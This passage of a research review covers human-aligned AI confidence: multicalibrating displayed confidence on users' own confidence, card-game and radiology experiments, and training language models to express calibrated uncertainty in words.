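The same figures can be harmless when the stakes are different. If failing to treat a patient who would benefit is four times as bad as treating one who wouldn't, c falls to 20%. The best decision is then to treat everyone, which is a monotone policy.

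A better AI trained on the same information wouldn't necessarily avoid the problem. Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez show that the theorem holds even when the AI's confidence is the true probability given everything the AI can observe. Nalisnick and colleagues trace the failure to the user's extra information, which ordinary calibration doesn't take into account. They also cite a related result by Peng and colleagues that no nontrivial fixed rule for combining the confidences of two or more calibrated predictors can guarantee a result at least as good as the worst predictor's.

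### How the two confidences come to conflict

The numbers in the table are contrived, but a common mistake can produce the same kind of conflict. Suppose the doctor has also looked at the scan and counts it twice. Treatment helps half of all patients, and her other evidence is independent of the scan given the outcome, so the correct log-odds are the log-odds from the scan plus the log-odds from her other evidence.

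| | Patient A | Patient B |
|---|---|---|
| Log-odds from the scan | +1 | −1 |
| Log-odds from other evidence | −2 | +2 |
| AI's confidence, from the scan alone | 73% | 27% |
| Doctor's own confidence, counting the scan twice | 50% | 50% |
| Correct chance that treatment helps | 27% | 73% |

The doctor is undecided about both patients and the AI's figure is lower for B, so a monotone policy can't favour B. But treatment is much more likely to help B. The doctor already gives the scan too much weight, so she can be undecided about a patient with a good scan only if the other evidence is bad.

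### Human-alignment and the cost of misalignment

Such conflicts can't occur under human-alignment, the property that Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez aim for. With b for the AI's confidence and h for the user's, it requires that

$$P(Y=1 \mid b, h) \le P(Y=1 \mid b', h') \quad \text{whenever } b \le b' \text{ and } h \le h'.$$

If this holds, some monotone policy is at least as good as any other. The best policy is to treat whenever the chance of success is above c. Raising either confidence can't lower that chance, so it never changes the best decision from treating to not treating.

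The *maximum alignment error* is the size of the worst violation:

$$\mathrm{MAE} = \max_{b \le b',\; h \le h'} \bigl[P(Y=1 \mid b, h) - P(Y=1 \mid b', h')\bigr].$$

In the example it is 0.30, because the chance of success drops from 55% to 25% when the doctor's own confidence rises from low to high while the AI's stays at 40%. A companion measure, the *expected alignment error*, averages the violations over all comparable pairs, counting pairs without a violation as zero.

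Alignment error, like ECE, depends on how the cases are grouped. Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez measured it in the data from the four tasks of Vodrahalli and colleagues. With three levels of user confidence and eight of AI confidence, the maximum error on the census task was 0.298. *Learning to Decide with AI Assistance under Human-Alignment* (Corvelo Benz, Straitouri and Gomez-Rodriguez, 2026) later analyzed the same data with four levels of user confidence and ten of AI confidence, and reported 0.673. A maximum is also sensitive to chance results in small groups, so a single large value may overstate the problem.

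If the maximum alignment error is α, the best monotone policy loses at most

$$\alpha\left[u(1,1)-u(0,1)+\tfrac{3}{2}\bigl(u(0,0)-u(1,0)\bigr)\right]$$

in average payoff compared with the best policy of any kind. When a right decision is worth 1 and a wrong one 0, this comes to 2.5α. The bound is reassuring if α is close to zero but says little otherwise. In the example it allows a loss of 75 percentage points, whereas the actual loss is 2.5. The doctor loses so little because her monotone policy goes wrong only where the chance of success is 55%, and there the better decision beats the worse one by just 10 points.

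The loss may be small in practice too. *Human-Alignment Influences the Utility of AI-assisted Decision Making* (Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez, 2025) describes a card game in which people received AI advice at several degrees of alignment. The best monotone policy was almost equally accurate in every group, but people's actual accuracy differed more, so the limit on monotone policies can't explain most of that difference. Better alignment may have helped mainly by making a good policy easier to find.

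### Calibrating at each level of own confidence

A designer can achieve alignment by making the AI's confidence multicalibrated, with the levels of the user's own confidence as the groups. When the AI displays 55%, the outcome then occurs 55% of the time, both among cases where the user's confidence is low and among those where it is high. Because the true chance equals the displayed figure at every level of user confidence, it rises whenever the figure rises and, for a given figure, doesn't depend on the user's confidence. Alignment therefore can't be violated. If the figures are off by up to α/2, the errors in two groups can add up to a violation of at most α.

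Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez adapt a standard recalibration method called uniform-mass binning, where "uniform mass" means that every bin holds the same number of cases:

1. Collect past cases, recording the user's own confidence before any advice, the AI's original confidence and the outcome.
2. Separate the cases by level of own confidence.
3. Within each level, sort the cases by the AI's confidence and divide them into equally large bins.
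4. In each bin, calculate how often the outcome occurred.
5. For a new case, ask for the user's own confidence, find the bin at that level that contains the AI's original figure, and display the bin's frequency.

Suppose a hospital has records of 400 past cases, 100 for each row of the first table, and the outcomes match the true chances exactly. With two bins per level, the method replaces the AI's figures as follows:

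| Own confidence | AI's original figure | Cases in bin | Treatment helped | New displayed figure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 40% | 100 | 55 | 55% |
| Low | 60% | 100 | 30 | 30% |
| High | 40% | 100 | 25 | 25% |
| High | 60% | 100 | 90 | 90% |

The alignment error is now zero. A doctor who treats whenever the displayed figure is above 50% follows a monotone policy and is right 72.5% of the time, the best possible result.

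However, the theory guarantees only that a good monotone policy exists, not that the doctor will use it. The new figure already includes her own confidence, so she should act on it directly. If she instead treats it as independent evidence, she will add its log-odds to her own. When her confidence is low, which corresponds to a 42.5% chance of success, and the display shows 55%, she gets −0.302 + 0.201 = −0.101, or 47%, and wrongly decides against treatment. Her other three decisions are right, so her accuracy is 70%, still higher than the 60% she would have got by adding log-odds with the AI's original figures.

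A doctor who uses the new figure correctly has little left to decide once she has stated her confidence, because a computer could apply the 50% threshold for her. Her final judgement adds something only if she knows more than her stated confidence conveys or learns something new after stating it.

### How much data the method needs

With too few cases in a bin, its frequency is unreliable. Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez give a number of cases that is sufficient at each level of own confidence:

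$$n = N\left(\frac{2\ln(2KN/\xi)}{\alpha^2}+2\right).$$

Here K is the number of levels, N the number of bins per level, α the largest acceptable alignment error, and ξ the acceptable probability of exceeding it. With four levels, five bins, α = 0.1 and ξ = 0.05, the formula gives about 6,700 cases per level, or 26,800 in total if the levels are equally common. Halving the acceptable error roughly quadruples the number of cases needed. If users rarely choose one of the levels, the designer has to collect many more cases overall to get enough at that level.

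For the card game, Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez used four levels and five bins. They recruited 302 people to supply calibration data and excluded 42, which left about 6,200 rounds. If the rounds were evenly divided among the levels, the formula would guarantee only that the alignment error was at most about 0.21. The measured error fell from 0.20 to 0.12, so the method can do better than its guarantee. But the researchers had an advantage that a hospital wouldn't have, because they knew the exact share of red cards in every pile and could average those shares instead of relying on the colour of the card drawn.

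Binning works here because each case belongs to exactly one level of the user's own confidence. An older algorithm by Hébert-Johnson and colleagues can also handle overlapping groups, such as age groups and hospitals. It repeatedly finds a group of cases whose average confidence differs too much from the actual frequency and shifts its confidence values by the difference, until no such group remains. To guarantee high precision, it needs far more data than binning. Halving the acceptable error multiplies the data required by about 45, apart from a logarithmic factor, compared with about four for binning with a fixed number of bins.

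### How this differs from inflation

Unlike an inflated figure, a figure from the binning method is calibrated, both overall and at each level of own confidence.

In this example, inflating the AI's confidence by doubling the log-odds would change its 40% and 60% to 31% and 69%. The doctor would still face the same four combinations in the same order, so no monotone policy could be right more than 70% of the time. This is true of every strictly increasing transformation that ignores her own confidence. The binning method can reverse the order of the figures and even the advice. When her confidence is low, it changes 40% to 55% and 60% to 30%.

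The new figure also discriminates better between patients whom treatment would help and those whom it wouldn't, because it reflects what the doctor knows. In the example, AUROC rises from 0.60 to 0.775, whereas doubling the log-odds would leave it at 0.60.

This is consistent with the rule that no adjusted figure can serve an ideal user better than the honest estimate. The doctor already knows her own confidence, so if she also knew the chance of success in each of the four rows, she could reach 72.5% with the original figures. The method helps because it learns those chances from thousands of past cases and combines her confidence with the AI's for her.

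### The cost of asking first

The system can't choose what confidence to display until the user has stated her own. In the card game, participants rated their confidence from 0 to 100 and guessed the colour before the AI's figure appeared. A doctor would need to do something similar for every patient, which takes time and rules out software that shows the advice together with the case. But she would have to form her own view before seeing the advice, which might limit the drop in effort that Agarwal and colleagues observed when people saw a confident prediction.

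People are generally poor at stating calibrated confidence, as Nalisnick and colleagues note. The binning method can work despite this, because it uses past outcomes to estimate what "low" and "high" indicate, but its users must apply those levels in the same way as the people who supplied the data. If one doctor says "high" when she is right 90% of the time and another when she is right 60% of the time, a figure calibrated on their combined data may be wrong for both. Separate bins for each doctor would solve this, but at 20 cases a day, one doctor would need more than five years to supply the 26,800 cases in the earlier calculation.

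The display could also change how people report their confidence. In the example, a doubtful doctor would see 55%, while a less doubtful doctor looking at the same scan would see 25%. A doctor who noticed this and wanted support for treating a patient could claim to be doubtful. If many did so, the frequencies in the bins would no longer be accurate and the designer would have to collect new data.

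The theory covers only decisions with two options and two possible outcomes. Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez think it could extend to more, but someone would first have to work out what payoffs to assume. Sorting a photograph into one of 16 categories involves a confidence for each category, and these don't form a single scale from low to high. A series of decisions in which one affects the next would be harder still. The theory also measures policies by their average payoff, which doesn't reflect whether the mistakes fall unfairly on particular people.

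### Learning the best policy

Even when the AI's confidence is well aligned, users have to learn how to act on it. Corvelo Benz and colleagues studied how quickly a learner can do this in principle. The learner makes T decisions in a row. It sees its own confidence and the AI's before each decision, and the outcome afterwards. Its *regret* is the total payoff it loses compared with someone who knew the best policy from the start.

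Without alignment, knowing what to do at one combination of confidences may reveal nothing about the others. The researchers prove that, for any way of learning, there are situations in which regret grows at least in proportion to

$$\sqrt{K \cdot M \cdot T},$$

where K is the number of levels of own confidence and M the number of different AI figures.

Perfect alignment makes the task simpler. At each level of own confidence, the best policy is to act whenever the AI's figure exceeds some cut-off. A learner can review its past cases at that level, find the cut-off that would have worked best, and apply it to the next case. Its regret then grows no faster than in proportion to

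$$\sqrt{K \cdot T \log T},$$

which doesn't depend on the number of AI figures. The researchers also prove a bound of √(T log T), without K, if there are few enough levels of own confidence relative to the number of decisions.

With four levels of user confidence and 100 possible percentages, the first expression is 20√T. After 10,000 decisions, the second is about 6√T. The comparison shows how much harder it is to learn 400 separate decisions than four cut-offs, though neither expression predicts actual losses, because both leave out unknown constants. Under perfect alignment, the cut-offs also never rise as the user's confidence rises. The method doesn't use this fact, so faster learning may be possible. With perfect multicalibration, the cut-off would be the same at every level of confidence, and a user who knew the stakes could calculate it without practice.

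The researchers tested the method in simulations with data from the card game and from the four tasks of Vodrahalli and colleagues. They ran each simulation 100 times with the cases in random order. In all four card-game groups and in every task except census, the cut-off method had lower regret than a learner that treated every combination separately. None of these data sets was perfectly aligned, but the method needs only a weaker condition, that at each level of the user's own confidence the outcome becomes more likely as the AI's figure rises. The census data clearly violated this condition.

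These learners were computer programs with perfect records of past cases, so the results show how much information the task requires, not how people learn. The theory also assumes that the user learns the outcome whatever she decides. A doctor who starts antibiotics before a laboratory culture is ready will still see the culture result, but a bank that rejects an applicant never learns whether that person would have repaid. Corvelo Benz and colleagues leave open how much alignment speeds up learning in cases like the bank's.

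## Experiments on confidence matched to the user's own

Two studies directly test the theory of human-alignment. Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez first reanalysed data from Vodrahalli and colleagues. From these data they could test only whether better alignment correlates with better decisions. They then ran an experiment in which they controlled the alignment.

### Four tasks compared

The reanalysis covered 15,063 predictions by 471 people in the four tasks with paintings, cities, sarcasm and census records. To keep the participants comparable, Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez included only those who lived in the United States and had been told that the advice was 80% accurate. They measured usefulness by AUROC, which here is how well confidence ratings separate cases where one particular answer is true from cases where it is false.

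| Task | Maximum alignment error | ECE of the AI | AUROC, AI alone | AUROC, people alone | AUROC, people with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cities | 0.013 | 0.066 | 0.844 | 0.790 | 0.847 |
| Art | 0.058 | 0.084 | 0.867 | 0.727 | 0.820 |
| Sarcasm | 0.224 | 0.085 | 0.899 | 0.825 | 0.865 |
| Census | 0.298 | 0.109 | 0.800 | 0.773 | 0.799 |

People with advice did better than people alone on every task, but they beat the AI only on the cities task, where alignment was best. Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez took this as support for the theory.

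The evidence for this is weak. With advice, people outperformed the AI on cities by only 0.003. They trailed it by 0.001 on census, the worst-aligned task, and by 0.047 on art, the second best aligned. People's performance without advice explains the results at least as well as alignment does. Without advice, they came closest to the AI on census and cities, the same two tasks on which they roughly matched it with advice.

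The tasks differ in many other ways, including the kind of knowledge they require. The AI was also best calibrated on cities and worst on census, so this comparison can't separate the effect of alignment from that of ordinary calibration. An experimenter would have to vary alignment within the same task to show that it causes better decisions. Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez acknowledged this and asked readers to treat their conclusions with caution until someone had run such an experiment.

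The ranking of the tasks by alignment is also uncertain, because the errors depend on how the cases are grouped. The eight levels of AI confidence averaged only about four questions each, so one misleading question can look like a failure of alignment. When Corvelo Benz and colleagues regrouped the data in 2026, the maximum error on sarcasm fell from 0.224 to 0.130 and the maximum on art rose from 0.058 to 0.108, which made the two tasks look about equally well aligned.

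The reanalysis gives better evidence about how people respond to the AI's confidence. At each level of their own confidence, people moved further towards an answer when the AI was more confident in it. They did this even on the art, sarcasm and census tasks, where higher AI confidence did not always mean the answer was more likely to be correct. This fits the assumption that users follow a monotone policy.

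### The card game

In 2025, Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez published an experiment with 703 online participants. It kept the task the same and varied the alignment. In each of 24 rounds, a computer picked one card at random from a pile of 65 red and black cards, and participants guessed its colour. They saw 21 cards from the pile, gave their confidence that the picked card was red, and made a first guess. They then saw the AI's confidence that the card was red and could revise their answers. A correct final guess earned a point, worth 12 pence, and a wrong one lost a point.

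The researchers constructed the piles so that the AI was calibrated. For each AI figure there were two types of pile, one with more red cards than the figure implied and one with fewer by the same number. Everyone saw each type once, so the two deviations cancelled out.

To change the alignment, the researchers varied how they selected the 21 cards people saw. One group saw cards drawn at random from the pile. In the other two groups, each card of one colour was four times as likely to be selected as each card of the other colour. This moved the mix of colours on display closer to the AI's figure in one group and further from it in the other.

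Suppose that the AI displays 54% and that the two piles contain 40 and 30 red cards. The design would then produce roughly these displays:

| Selection of cards | Red cards shown from the pile with 40 red (62%) | Red cards shown from the pile with 30 red (46%) |
|---|---|---|
| Towards the AI's figure | 7 of 21 | 15 of 21 |
| At random | 13 of 21 | 10 of 21 |
| Away from the AI's figure | 18 of 21 | 4 of 21 |

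In the top row, the bias is strong enough to overshoot the AI's figure. The participant sees more red cards when the pile contains fewer, so she is more confident in red when red is less likely. The AI's figure is 54% both times, so it doesn't help her notice this. In the other two rows, she is more confident in red when red is more likely.

A fourth group saw cards selected as in the top row, but the researchers had recalibrated the AI's figures with the binning method, using data from 302 other participants. The researchers divided the remaining 401 people about equally among the four groups and excluded 61 of them for unusual answers to simple test rounds. Participants did not know which group they were in. The researchers told all of them that the AI saw the whole pile but might make errors.

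| Group | Maximum alignment error | Expected alignment error | ECE of the AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cards selected at random | 0.06 | 0.0003 | 0.055 |
| Cards biased away from the AI's figure | 0.10 | 0.00065 | 0.090 |
| Cards biased towards the AI's figure | 0.20 | 0.00693 | 0.036 |
| Cards biased towards the AI's original figure, display recalibrated | 0.12 | 0.00236 | 0.033 |

Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez report that the worst-aligned of the three groups that saw the original figures had the lowest measured ECE. Better calibration therefore can't explain why the other two groups did better, though it might have explained the differences in the comparison of the four tasks.

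### Results with the original figures

The best guess in any round is the colour that makes up most of the pile. The researchers measured how often the final guess was the best one, separately for rounds in which the first guess was the best one and rounds in which it was not. They compare groups using an *evidence ratio*, which is the odds, given the data, that one group's rate is higher than another's.

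When the first guess was wrong, both well-aligned groups ended up with the best guess more often than the worst-aligned group, by at least 15 percentage points. The evidence ratio was above 100 for each comparison. When the first guess was right, the well-aligned groups kept it less often, by 1 point in one group and 2 in the other. The AI therefore corrected many more mistakes in these groups but also misled a few more people who had been right.

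These three groups had the same AI and display, so the 15 points come from changing the cards people saw. A designer of confidence displays can't usually make that kind of change. For example, a hospital that can change the figure beside a scan still can't choose what the doctor notices during the examination.

Changing the cards also changed which mistakes people made and what the AI displayed when they made them. For example, suppose a pile has 35 red cards (54%), but the selection favours black, so only about 6 of the 21 cards shown are red and the participant wrongly guesses black. With the same spread between piles as before, this mistake occurs in the group with cards biased away from the AI's figure when the AI displays 62%, which contradicts the guess, and in the group with cards biased towards it when the AI displays 46%, which agrees with the guess.

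This shows why alignment is useful, since the AI's figure tends to be high when the user is wrongly doubtful. But 62% overstates the true share of red cards in this pile, so some of the benefit in that group may have come from figures that were too high just when people needed persuading. A figure recalibrated for doubtful users would ideally be about 54%, which is accurate but much less persuasive.

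### The effect of changing only the display

Comparing the fourth group with the worst-aligned group tests the binning method directly, because both saw cards selected in the same way and only the AI's figures differed. Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez found that people in the fourth group ended up with the best guess about 2 percentage points more often, both when their first guess had been wrong and when it had been right.

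| Comparison with the worst-aligned group | First guess wrong | First guess right |
|---|---|---|
| Well-aligned groups, which saw different cards | +15 points or more (evidence ratio above 100) | −1 and −2 points (evidence ratio below 1) |
| Recalibrated display, cards selected in the same way | +2 points (evidence ratio 2.59) | +2 points (evidence ratio above 100) |

The evidence that the recalibrated display helped people correct their mistakes is weak, with an evidence ratio of 2.59, or a 72% probability that it helped at all. The evidence that it helped people keep a correct first guess is much stronger. This is an advantage over the well-aligned groups, in which the AI led some people to abandon correct guesses.

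Either way, the gain is small. If a pile is 62% red, changing a guess from black to red raises the chance of winning from 38% to 62%. Two more such changes in every hundred rounds would add about half a win.

The alignment errors don't explain why the two effects differ so much. Recalibration brought the maximum error close to that of the group whose cards were biased away from the AI's figure, and it cut the expected error to about a third of its original value. If people's success depended mainly on these errors, the recalibrated display should have produced most of the gain seen in that group when first guesses were wrong, but it produced no more than about a seventh.

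Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez expect that finer bins or more calibration data would reduce the alignment error further and produce a larger effect. Using only five bins per level in place of the AI's twelve original figures may have removed some useful differences between cases. Participants may also have misused the new figures by continuing to weigh the AI's confidence against their own, since nobody told them that it already took theirs into account.

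More practice might also increase the benefit. The researchers suggest that participants in the well-aligned groups could eventually learn when to trust themselves and when to trust the AI. Simulations by Corvelo Benz and colleagues are consistent with this, but their subjects were computer programs rather than people.

The card game also supports the assumption that people follow monotone policies. In every group, people were more likely to guess red when their own confidence in red was higher and when the AI's confidence in red was higher. This pattern holds on average, but 24 rounds per person were too few to check whether it holds for individuals.

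### When the user's own confidence changes

Matching a display to the user's own confidence works only if that confidence keeps the same meaning. In the white blood cell experiment described in *Miscalibrated AI improves human calibration*, practising with an AI changed how participants' stated probabilities related to how often the cells were really cancerous. The researchers fitted a curve to this relationship for each participant. The curve multiplies the log-odds of the stated probability by a number that would be 1 for someone neither too extreme nor too cautious.

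Before practice, the number was about 0.29 in the group that later saw the network's underconfident probabilities. Leaving aside a small general bias, this means that judgements stated with 90% confidence were right about 65% of the time. After practice, the number was 0.55, which corresponds to 77%. It hardly changed in the group that saw recalibrated probabilities or in the group that saw plain answers.

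If a designer had used the earlier judgements to calibrate a display for each level of users' own confidence, the display would treat people who said 90% after practice as less reliable than they had become. The designer would need new data from users who had already worked with the AI, and might have to collect it again if the new display changed their confidence. The experiment didn't test such a display, so it doesn't show how large or frequent these corrections would have to be.

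The result also depends on when the system asks for the user's confidence. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, average confidence on a five-point scale was 3.66 before any advice and 3.61 after participants saw the AI's answer. It rose to 3.81 after they read an explanation, although the explanation didn't make their answers more accurate. A display calibrated on ratings given before the advice would be miscalibrated for ratings the same person gave after the explanation.

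### Evidence from professionals

No experiment appears to have given professionals an AI confidence figure matched to their own confidence. The closest evidence concerns how well radiologists judge their own accuracy. *Revisiting the ABCs of Working with AI* (Martin, 2026) analysed 314,400 probabilities that 227 radiologists assigned to findings on chest X-rays, with and without AI predictions. The AI raised their agreement with a panel of five experts from 90.09% to 90.61%.

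Among radiologists of similar accuracy, those whose average confidence was closer to their accuracy gained more from the AI. A one-standard-deviation improvement in this measure went with an extra 0.49 points, almost as much as the average gain. This is consistent with the idea that people need a good sense of their own reliability to use advice well. It also suggests that improving users' calibration could be an alternative to adjusting the AI's display.

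However, Martin compared different radiologists and did not change anyone's calibration, so something else about the better-calibrated radiologists may explain their larger gains. The association was also smaller and no longer statistically significant when Martin measured calibration using ECE over ten groups of confidence values instead of the gap between averages.

In a smaller study of brain tumour scans, *Bidirectional human-AI collaboration in brain tumour assessments* (2025), 11 radiologists worked with and without an AI model. With the model, they were more confident when they were right and less confident when they were wrong. A radiologist counted as well calibrated if confidence rose with accuracy and high-confidence answers were right more often than low-confidence ones. Two of the 11 met this standard without the model, and eight did with it.

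The radiologists' input also helped the model. When working alone, the model gave the maximum confidence of 10 out of 10 on every case it got wrong, but its confidence was better calibrated when it had their input. The binning method also aims to correct the AI's confidence using a person's judgement. The finding doesn't show whether radiologists would make better diagnoses if they saw the corrected confidence.

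## Confidence in words, chosen for how readers take it

Most of the displays discussed so far showed a number. A chatbot usually answers in prose, and readers judge the answer's reliability from words such as "probably" and from the length and tone of the text. So a designer who knows the system's actual confidence estimate still has to find out what readers will infer from the wording.

### The gap between the model's confidence and the reader's

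*What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024) measured the gap between language models' confidence in their answers and readers' confidence in those answers. The study appeared in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in 2025. GPT-3.5 and PaLM2 answered multiple-choice exam questions, and GPT-4o mini answered trivia questions. The researchers calculated each model's confidence from the probabilities it assigned to the possible answers or, for trivia, to the statement that its answer was true. Each participant saw 40 questions with the model's answers and explanations, but no confidence figures, and estimated the chance that each answer was right.

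| Model | ECE: model | ECE: readers, ordinary explanations | ECE: readers, matched wording | AUROC: model | AUROC: readers, ordinary explanations | AUROC: readers, matched wording |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.104 | 0.264 | 0.150 | 0.751 | 0.589 | 0.694 |
| PaLM2 | 0.154 | 0.291 | 0.225 | 0.746 | 0.602 | 0.652 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.141 | 0.165 | 0.111 | 0.781 | 0.593 | 0.689 |

With ordinary explanations, readers were only slightly better than chance at telling right answers from wrong ones, although the models' own probabilities separated them fairly well. On the exam questions, readers also thought the models were more accurate than they were. Some of this overestimate may be due to the researchers picking questions so that the model's confidence varied evenly, which made the trivia set unusually hard. GPT-4o mini answered 63% of that set correctly, compared with 85% of a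 larger sample.

A further 179 participants saw explanations that began with "I am not sure", "I am somewhat sure" or "I am sure". Some explanations were long and some short, with medians of 115 and 34 words for GPT-3.5, and a third kind gave only the opening statement and the answer. Stronger wording and longer explanations both raised readers' confidence, but the extra length did not help readers tell right answers from wrong ones (AUROC was 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 with none).

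### Matching the wording to the model's confidence

The "matched wording" columns come from a simulation. Each participant saw a mixture of the three wordings, regardless of how confident the model was. Steyvers and colleagues then kept only the responses in which the wording happened to match the model's confidence. For GPT-3.5, this meant "not sure" when the model's confidence was 65% or less, "sure" when it was above 75%, and "somewhat sure" in between.

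They chose these cut-offs to get the best result on the same responses, so the table somewhat overstates how well the method works. Averaged over all the cut-offs they tried, readers' confidence in GPT-3.5's answers had an ECE of 0.203 and an AUROC of 0.649, still better than with ordinary explanations.

In the exam experiments, participants also chose their own answer after seeing the model's. Matching the wording helped them judge the model but did not make their own answers more accurate. They could tell that an answer was doubtful but seldom knew a better one. When they rejected the model's answer, they were right 33% of the time, while the model was right on 39% of the same questions.

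### What readers take "probably" to mean

Any such method depends on readers agreeing on what the words mean. According to *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?* (2026), a synthesis of 20 studies by Mosteller and Youtz found that different populations broadly agreed on most of 52 expressions, with "possible" as the exception. Individuals agree less, and *Variability in the interpretation of Dutch probability phrases* (2019) reports so much variation that it calls a table for translating phrases into numbers infeasible. One person's figures for "likely" and "unlikely" usually didn't add up to 100%.

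Terranova, Birch and Ross (2026), in *Internal, Verbalised, and Perceived Confidence in Multilingual LLMs*, asked ten native speakers of each of seven languages to read 80 chatbot answers and give the lowest and highest confidence each answer conveyed. The ranges averaged 22 to 29 percentage points, depending on the language, and some readers' ranges for the same answer didn't overlap. Japanese speakers gave lower figures than others for the most confident answers, while Italian and Hindi speakers gave higher ones for the least confident. A language model had written the answers separately in each language, so the phrases may also have differed in strength. The researchers excluded six readers whose figures for very confident or very doubtful answers fell outside set limits, which may have removed some real disagreement along with careless responses.

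Suppose a chatbot's honest estimate is 70% and it says that its answer is "probably" right. Reader A takes this to mean 55% and reader B takes it to mean 85%. Their average is exactly 70%, but both are 15 points off, and each makes a mistake in a different situation:

| The reader should act if the chance is above | Right choice at 70% | Reader A (believes 55%) | Reader B (believes 85%) |
|---|---|---|---|
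| 60% | Act | Doesn't act, wrongly | Acts, rightly |
| 80% | Don't act | Doesn't act, rightly | Acts, wrongly |

If A takes "very likely" to mean 70%, that phrase would lead A to the right choice in both situations, but it would make B even more overconfident. B needs a weaker phrase than "probably". To inform both readers equally well, a system that had information about them would have to describe the same estimate to each in different words.

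### Miscalibration or its cure

A percentage has a meaning that doesn't depend on who reads it. If a system displays 90% because its users will take this as 80%, the figure is miscalibrated even if it gives them accurate beliefs. "Probably" has no exact value, so its calibration depends on what readers take it to mean. Saying "very likely" to a reader who would take "probably" too weakly corrects a misunderstanding, as long as the designer is trying to convey the honest estimate. The choice of words is still limited, because hardly anyone would accept "almost certain" as a description of 55%.

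Choosing words in this way corrects only misreading. Someone who correctly understands a phrase as 70% may still give the AI too little weight against their own judgement. Using a stronger phrase to overcome this would give the reader a false belief, just as an inflated percentage does.

### Rewarding calibrated forecasts

Two methods from 2024 train a language model on how a reader responds to its text. Band, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Linguistic Calibration of Long-Form Generations*, call a model linguistically calibrated for a particular reader if that reader's forecasts are calibrated after reading what it writes. They trained Llama 2 7B towards this goal:

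1. The model writes eight paragraphs on a topic. A stronger model, Claude 2, merges them into one, stating more confidence in claims that appear more often. Training on these summaries teaches the model to express confidence at all.
2. The model then writes a paragraph on the subject of a trivia question.
3. A simulated reader, trained to imitate Claude 2's readings, uses the paragraph to list possible answers to the question and gives each a probability.
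4. The reward is the logarithm of the probability given to the right answer, and reinforcement learning makes well-rewarded paragraphs more likely.

This reward is highest on average when the reader's belief is accurate. If an answer has a 70% chance of being right and the only alternative has a 30% chance, a reader who believes 70% gives the model an average reward of −0.61, while one who believes 90% gives it −0.76. Because the reward depends on the reader's belief and not on the figure in the text, a model trained with a reader who took "90%" to mean 80% would learn to write "90%" when its own estimate was 80%.

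In the human evaluation, crowdworkers read paragraphs that three versions of the model wrote about 1,008 trivia questions, and said how confident they were in the answer each paragraph favoured.

| Training | Accuracy | ECE of human readers |
|---|---|---|
| Rewarded only for correct facts | 59.6% | 0.404 |
| Summaries only (step 1) | 57.4% | 0.163 |
| Full method | 60.1% | 0.116 |

The 0.404 is simply the error rate of the first version, whose paragraphs expressed no doubt and led readers to give almost every answer 100%. Band and colleagues had told readers to take the text literally and ignore their own knowledge, which partly explains this confidence, so other readers might have been more sceptical. Many of the trained model's confidence statements were plain percentages. The experiment therefore shows that the model learned to state useful figures, but it provides little evidence about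 phrases that readers interpret in different ways.

### Rewarding answers that a listener rightly accepts

Stengel-Eskin, Hase and Bansal (2024), in *LACIE*, used a simpler judgement, whether a listener would accept the answer. They sampled ten responses from the language model Mistral-7B to each of 10,000 trivia questions. A second copy of the model acted as the listener and estimated the probability that it would accept each response. They blanked out the answer itself so that the listener had to judge the phrasing. They counted a probability above 0.66 as acceptance.

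They then ranked the responses to each question. Right answers that the listener accepted and wrong answers that it rejected ranked highest, followed by right answers that it rejected, and then wrong answers that it accepted. They trained the speaker on about 14,000 pairs of responses to favour the better one in each.

Five crowdworkers then judged answers to 100 new questions, which the researchers presented as coming from a teammate in a trivia game. Leaving out questions whose answers the crowdworkers already knew, the results were:

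| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers accepted | 31 of 37 | 30 of 37 |
| Wrong or missing answers accepted | 32 of 42 | 17 of 41 |

This is a large improvement, but the test was small. Some of the improvement probably came from the model declining to answer, which can't mislead readers. In a separate automatic test, the share of questions it left unanswered rose from 1% to 25%. The crowdworkers compared the trained model only with the untrained one, not with a version trained on correctness without a listener. That version did less well than the full method in the automatic test, with an AUROC of 0.58 against 0.74.

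The trained model hedged more, but it also gave more details and sometimes sounded more authoritative. When it correctly dated the attack on Pearl Harbor to December, it expressed 100% confidence and added "Duh". Stengel-Eskin and colleagues warn that people may find working with such a model annoying.

### Methods since 2024

Several later methods leave out the listener and train models to state an honest number. *Beyond Binary Rewards* (2025) and *ConfTuner* (2025) both use the Brier score, which penalises the squared difference between the stated confidence and the outcome. *LLMs Should Express Uncertainty Explicitly* (2026) gives a model that states confidence p a reward of 2p − p² if it is right and −p² if it is wrong. If its real chance of being right is q, the average reward is

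$$q(2p-p^2) - (1-q)p^2 = 2pq - p^2,$$

which is highest when p = q.

Such training is clearly needed. *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses* (2026) found that models that answered 16% to 29% of a hard test correctly stated confidence 60 to 78 points above their accuracy. Terranova and colleagues also found that models' stated percentages were less well calibrated than their verbal hedges. But readers still have to interpret the number, even when it is honest.

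*Listener-Rewarded Thinking in VLMs for Image Preferences* (2025) uses a second model as a listener when training a model to judge which of two images people will prefer. The model earns an extra reward when its reasoning leads the listener to give the right image a probability above 50%. Otherwise the extra reward is zero, so a hesitant argument for the wrong image earns no more than a confident one, and the model has little reason to learn to express doubt.

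*Retrieval-Augmented Linguistic Calibration* (Yeh, Dong and colleagues, 2026) is a closer successor to the 2024 methods. Its method rewrites a finished answer without retraining the model. One version samples 20 answers to a question and measures what share of them agree. It recalibrates this share against past results, looks up hedges that readers would take to mean about the same probability, and has a language model rewrite the answer with them. The lookup also accounts for how much readers disagree about each hedge. On three sets of questions, this version reduced a form of ECE by 45% to 59%.

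The readers in these tests were three small language models. They also supplied the ratings used to choose the hedges, so the results show that the method works if people read hedges as these models do.

### When real readers differ from the simulated one

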